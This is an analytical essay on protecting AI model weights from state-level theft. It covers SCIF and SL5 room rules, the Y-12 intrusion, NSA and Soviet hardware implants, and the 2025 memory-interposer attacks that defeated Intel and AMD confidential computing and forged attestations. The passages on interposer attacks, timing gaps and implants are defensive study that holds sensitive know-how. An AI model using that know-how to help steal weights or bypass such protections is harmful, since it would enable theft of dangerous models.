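A room built to ICD 705, the directive that governs SCIFs, costs several times as much as ordinary office space, according to *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026). Many older rooms do not meet its requirements. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence told all US SCIFs to comply by the end of 2028, and contractors planned their spending around that date. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield reports that a memo of May 4, 2026 withdrew the planning mechanism behind the deadline, although the requirements remain in force.

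A SCIF is partly a tamper-evident device. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires that any break through the walls, including the parts above a false ceiling or below a raised floor, leave visible evidence. The standard also distinguishes closed storage, where staff lock everything in approved safes, from open storage, where material can stay out on desks and machines. A room full of accelerators would presumably count as open storage, because accelerators have to keep weights in memory while they run.

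Guards have to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes for closed storage. For open storage they have 5 minutes, or 15 if the room has an outer layer of security such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate. A later section considers whether these times are short enough to stop someone copying weights. The guards then have to protect the room until someone cleared to enter it arrives, normally within an hour. That person inspects the inside, tries to find the cause and resets the alarm, which the system is not allowed to do itself.

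The SL5 draft of March 2026 adapts these rules for AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues call the protected areas Red Zones. Every machine with network access to protected weights must be in one, including office computers. Only people with the highest of the draft's five vetting levels may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including a chip vendor's technicians, needs an escort from that group the whole time, and the company must log what they do.

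| | US intelligence rooms | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the room | A government accrediting official | The company's own chief security officer or site security manager |
| Alarm response | 5 minutes for open storage without outer layers, otherwise 15 | 5 minutes for open storage, 15 for closed |
| Entrances | A vestibule where practical | Interlocking doors at every entrance |
| People present | Cleared staff, who escort others | At least two authorized people at all times |
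| Radio shielding | Where a specialist recommends it | Always, plus shielded racks for systems that process protected weights |

The draft calls for racks with 100 decibels of shielding between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which would cut the power of leaking radio emissions by a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure racks need that much.

The draft also leaves open whether systems holding weights need isolation by rack, by room or by building. Isolating each rack would stop a technician repairing one rack from reaching the weights in the others, but it would require thousands of locks and alarms. Isolating a whole building takes far fewer, but anyone who gets inside is then close to every rack. A room or a cage of a few dozen racks looks like a reasonable compromise, though the draft offers no evidence for any of the three. Racks in separate rooms may still share power,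 cooling and fire suppression, and how to isolate those is another open question.

The draft also asks whether a company's certification of its own rooms means much. Even an honest security officer may face pressure to approve a room that is losing money every day it stands idle. Outside inspectors would help, but ICD 705 accreditation is for rooms that hold government secrets, and a company's weights normally aren't classified.

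### Commercial cages

Many companies that rent space in a shared data center put their racks in a cage, typically made of steel mesh with a badge reader on the door. The mesh lets air through and keeps other tenants' technicians away from the servers, which is enough for most customers. But someone left alone with the cage for long enough can cut the mesh or push a tool through it, and the mesh isn't designed to block radio emissions. A room built like a SCIF, the type of secure room the US government uses for classified intelligence, is much harder to enter without leaving a trace.

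The largest cloud companies use more than a mesh cage. Microsoft says that anyone entering the server floor of an Azure data center passes through a full-body metal detector on the way in and out. People may bring in only approved devices, and cameras watch the front and back of every rack. These are sensible precautions against someone carrying a disk out.

AI developers have published less about the rooms where their models run. In a 2024 post on securing AI infrastructure, OpenAI listed two-person rules and round-the-clock monitoring among the conventional measures it expected AI data centers to need. It also suggested research into remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data center or wipe its data after suspected tampering, which would give a cage some of an HSM's automatic response. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to model weights. That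 rule controls access through software and may not stop a technician with physical access to a rack. None of these descriptions includes false-alarm rates, response times or the results of practice break-ins, so outsiders can't tell how well the measures work.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined the most widely used general standards and concluded that none was designed for AI training. It also reported that data center standards rarely call for enough protection against emissions that leak information, except at classified sites.

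NIST's July 2026 draft on the subject covers only the computing environment. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) leaves the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a related initiative. The Security Industry Association (2026) published general principles, also in July 2026, but detailed advice on physical security is still to come. The SL5 draft, which is only at version 0.1, has by far the most specific physical requirements of these documents.

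### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on July 28 that year, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds most of the US stockpile of highly enriched uranium. They sang and chanted until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later, according to *Y-12 Drops Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO.

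The inspector general of the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the site, conducted the official investigation. *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) shows that the alarms worked. Operators knew immediately that several had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building searched for the cause with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the trespassers when they appeared on the screen. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

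Guards heard the protesters hammering on the wall and took them for maintenance workers, who often arrived at night without warning. The first officer on the scene did not notice the protesters until they walked up to the patrol vehicle and surrendered.

Broken equipment made this worse. A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not rate its cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. A second device had a feature that would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone, but the feature wasn't working. Staff had tested only whether the device was sending a signal and couldn't say how long the fault had lasted.

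Managers had relied on sending guards to check alarms wherever the equipment had failed. A senior official said that this habit and false alarms may have made the guards complacent. The SCIF rules are much stricter about repairs. A technician must start repairing a faulty alarm system within four hours, and cleared staff normally have to occupy the room until the system works again.

Managers at Y-12 received a list of broken equipment every day but never worked out what the faults meant in combination. The site's official ratings stayed high because they were based largely on the contractors' assessments of themselves, which is a reason to doubt the self-certification in the SL5 draft. Y-12 also had one contractor for its guards and another for its alarms and cameras, and the two had conflicting priorities. A rented AI data center could easily have the same problem, since the AI company,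 the landlord and the guard company may all be separate businesses.

Y-12 was partway through a security upgrade when the protesters arrived. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that the project had cost more than $50 million and met its formal requirements. But to save money, the site had connected a more sensitive alarm system to its old sensors and wiring, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25%. Over the 27 months from May 2012, these made up more than 35% of all alarms operators handled. Operators said the constant interruptions made it harder to do their jobs. A consultants' review estimated that fixing everything would cost about $300 million, although officials said the true figure was unknown.

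The 2012 intrusion at Y-12 is only one case, and it provides little evidence about the inner layers because the protesters never got inside the building. They also wanted to be found. But a wealthy and experienced organization, guarding material that everyone agreed was dangerous, failed to act on working alarms. More sensors would not have helped, and an AI company would have no obvious reason to do better.

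Adding sensors may even make security worse. The SCIF rules allow one false alarm every 30 days for each separately armed section. If a data center with 2,000 racks armed each one separately, it could stay within that limit and still have 67 false alarms a day, or about one every 22 minutes, and guards would soon expect the next alarm to be false too.

### Cameras that nuclear inspectors leave behind

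The IAEA's nuclear inspectors can't watch every storage pool themselves, so they leave cameras running between visits. The cameras have sealed housings and backup batteries. Because the state under inspection controls the building, inspectors need a way to tell whether someone has altered the recordings.

A camera can sign its pictures cryptographically, using a secret key stored inside its protected housing. Each signature covers the picture and the time it was taken, so if someone changes even one pixel, the signature no longer matches. Numbering the pictures reveals whether any are missing, and encryption keeps outsiders from viewing them. Breaking into the housing to steal the key should leave evidence or erase the key, much as in an HSM.

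A signature shows that a picture came from a particular camera, but someone could still switch off the lights or hold a photograph in front of the lens. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras together and look for gaps in the record.

Inspectors also have to get the recordings. In February 2021 Iran stopped handing over data from some of the IAEA's cameras. After a sabotage attack that June damaged cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj, inspectors found that the storage medium from one of them was missing. A data center can easily send signed pictures to another site as soon as the camera takes them, which would reduce this risk as long as the people who run the data center can't delete the copies.

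Moving a cask of spent nuclear fuel takes a long time and a crane, so one picture every few minutes may be enough for inspectors to catch it. Plugging a device into a server takes seconds, so a data center would need continuous video that shows what the technician's hands are doing inside the rack, and someone would have to watch it live or check it soon afterwards.

### Guards, technicians and monitoring software

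A cage moves much of the trust from the hardware to the people around it. Opening a sealed module counts as an attack no matter who does it, but some people must be allowed into a cage, and a state intelligence service will try to recruit them. The SL5 draft calls for background checks, interviews and rescreening every 13 months for the most trusted staff. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private employers are limited in what they can learn about a person, and ask whether companies will need government help with vetting.

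Requiring two people to be present limits the damage one recruited insider can do, but the second person has to understand the work, as with resealing a server tray. A guard can stop a technician from wandering off but probably can't spot a network card with a hidden transmitter. A second engineer is a better check, especially if a manager picks the pairs at random shortly before each job, so that two corrupt colleagues can't arrange to work together.

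Guards need surprise tests, and these are easy to undermine. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, during the checks that followed the Y-12 break-in, an inspector found a copy of a security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take it.

The monitoring software needs protection as well. An attacker who controls the badge system can issue themselves a valid badge, and one who controls the alarm system can switch off a sensor before entering. In 2021, Bloomberg reported that hackers had accessed live video from about 150,000 security cameras run by the company Verkada, including some in hospitals, jails and a Tesla warehouse. The hackers got in using an administrator's login details, which they had found on the internet.

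The SCIF rules address some of this. The alarm control panel must be inside the protected room, and its signals must normally be encrypted when they leave the room. Only cleared people may arm or disarm the system, and if anyone can reprogram part of it remotely, the operator must monitor the network continuously. The alarm system may not include video or audio monitoring without special approval. In an AI data center, the alarm system should also be separate from the network that runs the servers, so that a hacker who breaks into one cannot switch off the other.

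## What can a state service do once it reaches the hardware?

A state intelligence service can reach AI hardware by four routes. It can alter equipment before the buyer receives it, enter the site in secret, recruit someone who works there, or seize the site openly. A protection that works well against one route may be useless against another. For example, a seal can reveal a secret entry, but it doesn't stop soldiers who have no need to hide their entry.

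### Altering equipment before delivery

Soviet agents hid bugs in IBM electric typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The NSA found the first bug in July 1984, during an operation called Project GUNMAN, and eventually found 16. The earliest dated from a shipment in October 1976, about eight years before the discovery. Maneki (2012) writes in *Learning from the Enemy*, a history published by the NSA, that Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs had the typewriters. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a bug in half an hour.

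Each bug sat inside a metal bar that looked like one solid piece. It sensed the movements that positioned the typing ball, converted them into a four-bit code for each character, and sent the codes by radio in brief bursts. It could store eight codes, or 32 bits. At 32 bits per burst, sending a modern 256-bit key would take eight bursts, and sending a terabyte of weights would take 250 billion. Like a side channel, an implant this slow mainly threatens keys, though it may also help an attacker find a faster way in.

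US inspectors had several chances to find the bugs. In 1978 a technician examined some of the typewriters but X-rayed only the motor and parts of the power supply, assuming a bug would draw its power there, when the bugs at that time ran on batteries. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney that year and never worked out what it was for. The Soviets could switch the bugs off remotely during inspections, and they hid the bugs' signals among those of their television stations.

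The NSA began a serious search only because a friendly government had found a bug in its own embassy. Even then, the technician who found the first bug in a typewriter said he had been lucky. His colleagues argued the next morning about whether it was a bug, because some typewriters had extra circuits for legitimate reasons. Many of them had expected to find bugs in encryption equipment, but the typewriters handled text before anyone encrypted it. A server running a model is vulnerable in the same way because it also handles unencrypted data.

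Random checks might not have helped much. The embassy needed about 250 typewriters, and 13 of the bugged ones were in Moscow. Thoroughly X-raying ten at random would have had about a 40% chance of including a bugged one. Someone trying to steal weights may need to alter only one server out of thousands, which random checks would be much less likely to find.

### How the NSA protected the replacements

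The NSA replaced the embassy's electronic equipment in 1984, apart from most of the typewriters, and took precautions against bugging in transit. According to Maneki, staff X-rayed every item and took it apart to record what it looked like inside. They coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering and sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not reproduce. The crates traveled as diplomatic cargo, exempt from Soviet customs inspection, and the staples in their burlap wrapping had microscopic markings. Light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened the doors.

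Two cleared couriers also accompanied the shipment, and US personnel guarded it in a German warehouse. At the embassy, an NSA employee set up alarms in the attic where the equipment stayed overnight and ran the wires down to the Marine guards.

As far as the NSA knows, the Soviets did not interfere with any of the equipment. That's encouraging, but the Soviets may never have tried, because the NSA had kept the plan secret and moved quickly. The operation was also small by data center standards. It involved about 10 tons of equipment, and a single rack of AI servers can weigh more than a ton.

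The NSA has used the same route itself. Its internal newsletter article *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), made public in 2014, describes intercepting servers, routers and other network devices on their way to customers. Staff took the shipments to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged the devices and sent them on. The article calls such operations some of the most productive by the agency's hacking unit. In one case, an implant first made contact after several months, then gave the NSA a way to explore the network. A test on the day of delivery could easily miss an implant that stays inactive for that long.

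The published documents included photographs of NSA employees opening a Cisco box, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the 2010 article gave no information about specific Cisco products. Cisco responded by shipping equipment to decoy addresses, which makes sense for a router that thousands of customers might have ordered. Few companies order AI racks by the thousand, so a false name on the delivery note probably wouldn't fool a state service.

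### Which protections apply to a shipment

Tamper-evident packaging can reveal interference in transit if someone checks it on arrival and knows what the genuine packaging looks like. A battery-powered mesh or a PUF cover can also protect a device in transit. New accelerators contain no weights, so the mesh has only the device's own keys to erase. Erasing them can be enough if the owner sends weights only to devices that can prove their identity, because a device that has lost its identity key will never receive any.

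These protections fail if the service makes its change before the manufacturer closes the enclosure. The implant is inside the protected boundary, and the mesh keeps the owner's inspectors from reaching it. X-rays may still help them find it, but only if they have a reliable picture of an unaltered device. GUNMAN's staff often found that the official diagrams did not match the equipment the embassy had received.

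An implant can also be built into a chip. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes a malicious circuit that reads weights directly from the chip's memory and leaks them by radio. It works on any type of model and doesn't need to interfere with the circuits that do the computing. However, the chip must already contain a radio transmitter, which is normal for a phone chip but not for a data center accelerator. Larger models also take longer to leak, and a trillion 8-bit weights would take about three months at a million bits per second. A cap on outgoing network traffic would not affect a radio signal, so the operator would also need shielding.

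### Secret entry

In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers parked a rented car next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to the Dutch defense ministry, the trunk contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi network. Dutch military intelligence caught the men and put them on a plane to Moscow. The ministry made the case public that October, and Russia called the trip routine. A US indictment published the same day said that Russian military intelligence sent such teams abroad when remote hacking had failed or not given enough access. If that is typical, better software security at AI companies will lead to more on-site operations against them.

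The officers did not enter the building, so no seal or mesh inside it could have detected them. The relevant protections against an attack from the parking lot are radio shielding and a ban on wireless equipment near the weights. Counterintelligence officers stopped this attack, but private companies don't have their own.

Seals, door switches and cameras become useful once a spy has to go inside. The spy usually needs the visit to stay secret, especially when leaving an implant, because the owner will remove any implant they find. Tamper-responsive modules are better still, because a spy who breaks into one should get nothing and leave a disabled module as evidence. But if modules often fail by accident, one more failure may not attract much attention.

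The spy's best option may be to attack equipment outside the sealed hardware. A data center has network switches, cables, power systems and maintenance ports, and no design for a protected boundary covers all of them. Encryption keeps a tapped cable from revealing the weights, but it does less against a spy who uses a maintenance port to send the servers commands they accept as genuine.

### Recruiting an insider

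Seals and cages are weakest against insiders who have permission to open them, even when two people must be present. A tamper-responsive module that nobody is allowed to open protects much better against technicians.

Engineers and managers with the right permissions don't have to open the hardware. Someone who can approve new firmware may be able to switch off the module's protections, and someone who can authorize a copy of the weights can send it to the wrong place. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, similarly had access to encryption keys through his job and sold them to the Soviet Union, so the physical protection of the encryption machines made no difference.

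In October 2026, federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) alleges that the recorder was plugged into the back of a television and that OpenAI staff found it about two days later. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), and a judge has set the trial for January 20 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). The engineer is charged only with intercepting oral communications, not with working for a foreign government.

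The alleged target was conversations, so the case provides no evidence about how well hardware protects weights. But executives might discuss security in such a room, and a cage around the servers would not protect what they say.

### Open seizure

A state that seizes a data center by force gives up secrecy but gets as much time with the hardware as it wants. Tamper evidence is useless here because the owner already knows about the seizure. The protections that matter are tamper response and a command that lets staff or a remote operator erase everything at once, as the EP-3's crew did with their encryption devices. Cutting the power also helps the defenders a little, because accelerator memory soon loses its contents without it.

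More careful attackers would keep the power on. They could capture the staff and make them continue running the model, and no sensor would trip because nobody would open an enclosure. The owner could send a remote shutdown command, but only if the attackers had not cut the network connection. It would be safer for each module to require fresh permission from the owner at regular intervals and erase its keys when permission stops arriving, but an ordinary network failure could then shut down the whole site.

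If the data center is on its territory, a government may be able to order the local operator to cooperate and keep quiet, without sending soldiers. Staff who obey will have valid badges and work orders, so the sensor readings will look like those from an attack by several insiders.

### Three attacks on servers in 2025

Three of the four routes can put an attacker in front of an open server. Confidential computing should then be the last protection, since the processor encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it is a genuine chip running the expected software. A company could withhold the key to its weights until a server provides a valid attestation.

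In 2025, university researchers showed that cheap equipment can defeat this protection. In each attack, they placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The attacks targeted Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which are all confidential computing features.

| Attack | Targets | Equipment cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) | SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Data in protected memory |
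| WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) | SGX, with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | A key that SGX uses to sign attestations |
| TEE.fail (mostly the WireTap team) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from software protected by SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM uses an interposer that secretly redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The interposer behaves normally while the server starts and becomes malicious later, so startup checks don't detect it. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an earlier attack from the same group, but KU Leuven says the new one shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed. The attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

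WireTap and TEE.fail observe memory traffic without changing it. They work because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. An observer can learn which results correspond to which data and so recover a key without breaking the cipher. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the DDR4 interposers at $50 to $1,000.

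The TEE.fail team says earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *Poster: TEE.fail* that hobbyists could build the team's version with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and secondhand parts. The team took an attestation key from an Intel server with fully trusted, up-to-date status and could use it to sign false attestations for computers that had no protection.

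This also undermined the protection of GPUs. The team presented another computer's attestation as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU workloads without any confidential computing. A company that releases weights to any server that presents a valid attestation could therefore send them to a thief. The attack did not involve reading the GPU's memory.

The team also targeted Secret Network, a blockchain system in which every participating server shares one master key. They could extract a key from one server, use it to get the master key, and read the whole network's confidential data. An AI company that serves the same model from thousands of machines has a similar problem.

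The TEE.fail attack required control of the server's operating system as well as physical access to its memory slots. The server's owner can easily get both, but a spy with a few minutes in a data center would have to compromise the operating system separately. That is little comfort, because a state service that sends someone into the building probably also has hackers working on the software.

### The vendors' position and the search for a fix

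Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

The vendors' position is fairly reasonable, because they designed these features to protect a customer's data from other software in a data center and rely on the data center's operator for physical security. Chuang and colleagues think the problem is that many users, especially blockchain projects, treat the features as protection from the operator. Anyone who hopes confidential computing will protect weights from a state service with physical access is making the same mistake.

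Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption engine in current processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions built into the chip, so a software update can't fix the encryption. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this type of attack because it encrypted the same data differently each time it was written. That version supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, and Intel weakened the encryption when it raised the limit for servers to a terabyte, which is about what a big model needs.

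*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a stopgap that proves who manages a server. The organization that runs the server signs a certificate for the unique identity number of its processor, and anyone checking an attestation also checks that certificate. In tests, the extra check added only about 5 milliseconds. The scheme should stop a thief from passing off a computer in their garage as one in a guarded data center, even if they have stolen an attestation key from a machine outside that data center.

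The proposal explicitly excludes attacks by people who can physically reach the organization's own servers and attacks through hardware compromised in the supply chain. A state service is most likely to attack in these two ways. If a spy opens a server in the right building, the server's certificate remains valid until the operator notices the intrusion and revokes it.

The closest successor from 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describes how software alone, without physical access, can extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors. The chip uses this secret to derive the key that signs its attestations. As with the software attacks on HSMs, an enclosure around the server would not have detected this attack.

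### From an open server to a sealed one

These attacks used the connection to ordinary memory modules, which anyone can unplug. Accelerators keep their weights in high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers mount in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. But *CloakLM* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential computing leaves the weights unencrypted in GPU memory, although it encrypts data traveling between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs. Encrypting the weights in memory would slow every calculation too much. Access controls stop unauthorized software from reading the weights, but someone who managed to tap the memory's wiring would not have to break any encryption.

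None of the three teams attacked a tamper-responsive enclosure, so their results are no evidence that one would fail. If an enclosure surrounded the main circuit board, an attacker would have to get through its mesh to reach the memory slots, and by then the module should have erased its keys. The attacks are therefore a strong argument for building such enclosures. They also show that the enclosure has to cover the ordinary memory and the main processor as well as the accelerators, because a boundary around the accelerators alone would leave the attestation keys exposed.

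They also make supply-chain attacks more worrying. An interposer installed before the enclosure is closed would already be inside the mesh, and Battering RAM shows that an interposer can behave normally at startup, so a quick test might miss it. The manufacturer would have to inspect each server just before sealing it, using people the owner trusts.

A state service's capabilities beyond this are much harder to judge. The public knows about GUNMAN because another government found a bug, about the NSA's interceptions because of a leak, and about the team in The Hague because it was caught. Undiscovered successes are missing from the record, so the public cases can't show how often such operations succeed. The equipment is probably also better than these cases suggest. The circuits in the Soviet typewriters used a type of memory that the NSA's engineers had never seen.

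The known cost of memory attacks fell suddenly from about $170,000 to less than $1,000. The lower figure is what a university team spent on secondhand equipment, and an intelligence service could have had better equipment for years. An operator should therefore assume that a service that can open an ordinary server unobserved can also get the server's keys.

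## What is detection worth if it does not prevent the theft?

An owner who learns that someone has stolen a key can revoke it and issue a new one, as US authorities did after the EP-3 landed in China. This remedy does not work for model weights, because a thief can run a copied model on their own machines without connecting to the owner's systems.

Detecting the theft of a key that encrypts weights can protect them if the thief has not yet copied the encrypted file. The owner can then re-encrypt the file under a new key, which makes the stolen key useless. If the thief already has a copy, the old key will still open it. An earlier copy is quite likely, because operators are tempted to guard a file less closely when it is encrypted. An owner who discovers the theft of a key late therefore needs access records that go back far enough to show whether anyone copied the file.

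### What the owner can still do

Finding an implant lets a company end its access. This is worth a lot to a company that keeps training new models, because an undiscovered implant may be able to steal each one, and the next model may be worth more than the one already stolen. When the US removed Soviet bugs from its embassy's typewriters, it could not recover what staff had already typed, but it protected what they typed afterward.

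The discovery may also show how the thief got in, so other sites with the same equipment can check for the same kind of break-in. If an insider helped, finding that person may matter more than replacing keys or hardware. The US Navy regularly issued new keys, but John Walker and his accomplices kept selling them until 1985. Work orders and door records can narrow the search to people who had access to the altered tray, if the operator has kept those records for the whole time the implant was there.

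Detecting a theft helps other people prepare, because the owner has tested the model and can warn them roughly what it can do. If the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, the owner can use its own copy to help software companies find and fix them before the thief exploits them. Governments will also want to know who has the weights, but they may not be able to tell from an implant, because an intelligence service can build one from parts that anyone can buy.

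### Copying against the clock

None of this stops the first theft. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, pointed out that intrusion detectors provide no protection by themselves and have to work together with barriers and a response. For weights, the condition is

*detection time* + *response time* < *time the thief needs to reach the weights and copy them*,

counting from the moment the thief first does something that a sensor could notice.

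A thief who has reached the weights and can copy 10 gigabytes per second needs 100 seconds to copy a terabyte. Guards who arrive after 5 minutes, the strictest limit in the rules for US intelligence rooms, are 200 seconds too late. To give them time, the operator would have to keep the copying speed below about 3.3 gigabytes per second. If RAND is right that the useful part of a model may be ten times smaller, the limit drops to 0.33 gigabytes per second. A cap on the data center's outgoing traffic wouldn't slow a thief who copies the weights at the rack onto their own storage device.

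Part of the delay comes before any guard starts moving. In an example by the security writer Schwartau, robbers smash a jewelry store's window and the alarm detects it within a second. Calling the police, analyzing the call and dispatching a car then take 20 seconds each, and the car needs another one to four minutes to arrive. The thief in the data center would have finished before even the fastest car got there. *Modeling Information Processes and Deriving Measurable Requirements in Physical Protection System Design* (Akhundov and Hashimov, 2026) likewise treats delays between detection, decision and dispatch as a limit on a site's protection, alongside its sensors, barriers and guards. At Y-12, operators knew about the alarms immediately, but the steps after detection failed.

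An automatic response does not depend on guards. The table shows how much a thief could copy before different responses take effect, if copying starts at the moment of the break-in. The faster speed comes from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which gives it for the connection between an H100 GPU and the wider network.

| Response | Time | Copied at 10 GB per second | Copied at 128 GB per second |
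|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh and automatic erasure | 1 millisecond | 10 MB | 128 MB |
| Anti-tamper radio, one reading | 0.7 seconds | 7 GB | 90 GB |
| Anti-tamper radio, average of ten readings | 7 seconds | 70 GB | 896 GB |
| Guards | 5 minutes | The whole terabyte | The whole terabyte |

The radio's speed would hardly matter if the thief copied the model slowly, but at the higher copying speed most of the model could be stolen before the radio finished averaging. The thief first has to get a probe to the memory, though, and a good enclosure should react before then.

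The one-millisecond figure is somewhat optimistic, because it covers only erasing a key, and the response also has to clear the weights from accelerator memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can write to it at about 3 terabytes per second, so overwriting everything would take at least 27 milliseconds. All the accelerators could do this at the same time, and in that time a thief copying at 10 gigabytes per second would get about 270 megabytes. However, the overwriting needs power and depends on circuits that the attacker hasn't already disabled.

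### Which sensors are early enough?

An IAEA handbook on protecting nuclear sites sets out a method for checking whether detection would come early enough. Analysts list each step on an intruder's route, how long it takes and which sensors might detect it. A sensor is "timely" if guards responding to its alarm can arrive before the intruder finishes. The last timely sensor on a route is the route's critical detection point.

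A thief might need one minute to get from the corridor door to the cage, one minute to reach the rack, two minutes to open a tray and attach a device, and 100 seconds to copy the weights, for a total of 340 seconds. Guards who respond to the corridor alarm in 300 seconds would arrive 40 seconds before the copying finishes. If the first alarm came from the cage door, they would arrive 20 seconds too late. Sensors on the rack or the tray would raise the alarm even later, so improving them would not help the guards arrive in time, although they could still trigger an automatic erasure.

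If there are *K* timely sensors and sensor *i* detects the intruder with probability *P<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of interrupting the theft is

*P*(interruption) = 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *P<sub>K</sub>*).

If a door switch detects 90% of intruders and a camera detects 50%, the chance that at least one of them detects an intruder is 95%. This assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is wrong if an attacker can switch off both at the alarm panel. Analysts then multiply the chance of detection by the chance that the guards win once they arrive. If that is 80%, the protection works 76% of the time. They repeat the calculation for every route, and the site is only as secure as the worst one, since a capable attacker will look for it.

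The IAEA points out that delay helps responders only after the first detection. If a thief can spend an hour cutting through a thick wall unnoticed, the wall has given the guards no time to respond. A cheap vibration sensor on the outside would give them most of that hour. Many data center owners could probably gain more from moving an alarm outward than from strengthening an inner door.

### An implant that waits for months

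A slow radio implant may need about three months to leak a terabyte, so even a monthly inspection could detect it and interrupt the theft. The difficulty is identifying which tray contains the implant.

Consider a data center with 10,000 trays. Each month inspectors choose 500 at random, and an inspection finds an implant 90% of the time. If one tray has been altered, the chance of finding it in a given month is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. The chance rises to 13% after three months and 42% after a year, and finding the implant takes 22 months on average. To have a 90% chance of finding it within three months, the inspectors would have to inspect about 6,000 trays a month, which means opening each tray roughly every seven weeks.

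Even these figures may be too favorable, because they assume that inspections are independent. If one X-ray misses an implant, the next probably will too. Cankaya warns that attackers can practice in secret on replicas of the equipment and use only the methods that have proved reliable. Against an implant designed to evade a particular inspection, the 90% could fall close to zero. Repeating that inspection would then be almost useless, and varying the inspection methods would help more.

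Some implants stay inactive and then send everything quickly. The inactive period gives inspectors more chances to find the implant, but once transmission starts, defenders again have only seconds or minutes to respond. The best time for a thorough inspection is therefore before a tray receives any weights, because an implant found then has had nothing to steal.

Electronic reporting can sometimes shorten the wait. *Technical Options* suggests that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that operators can investigate any that go silent. This would reveal a broken enclosure within minutes, even if the intruder had cut its alarm line, but it wouldn't reveal an implant added in the supply chain.

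### Why weaker seals may be enough for a treaty

Inspections work far better when the cheater has to alter many trays. If the inspectors sample a share *s* of the trays and recognize an altered one with probability *d*, their chance of finding at least one of *n* altered trays is approximately

1 − (1 − *sd*)*ⁿ*.

With the same 500 inspections a month and 90% detection, this gives the following odds.

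| Altered trays out of 10,000 | Found within one month | Found within three months | Found within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 37% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 90% | 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 99% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

A treaty that limits AI development would mostly deal with large numbers of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A tray in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack holds four GPUs, so a state that wanted to misuse 4,000 GPUs would have to tamper with about 1,000 trays.

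At that scale even a poor seal can be useful. Suppose the state's technicians are so skilled that inspectors recognize only one in ten of the altered trays they inspect. The inspectors would still have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 within a month. If a thief needed to alter only one tray, their chance of finding it would be 0.5%. *Technical Options* similarly considers tamper evidence sufficient for verification, where the aim is to detect tampering with many devices, but notes that stealing data may require compromising only one.

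The large numbers don't help if a forged seal looks exactly like a genuine one, because the inspectors will miss all 1,000. Johnston's results suggest that this is a realistic worry. But the state would have to forge all 1,000 seals without a mistake and keep everyone involved quiet.

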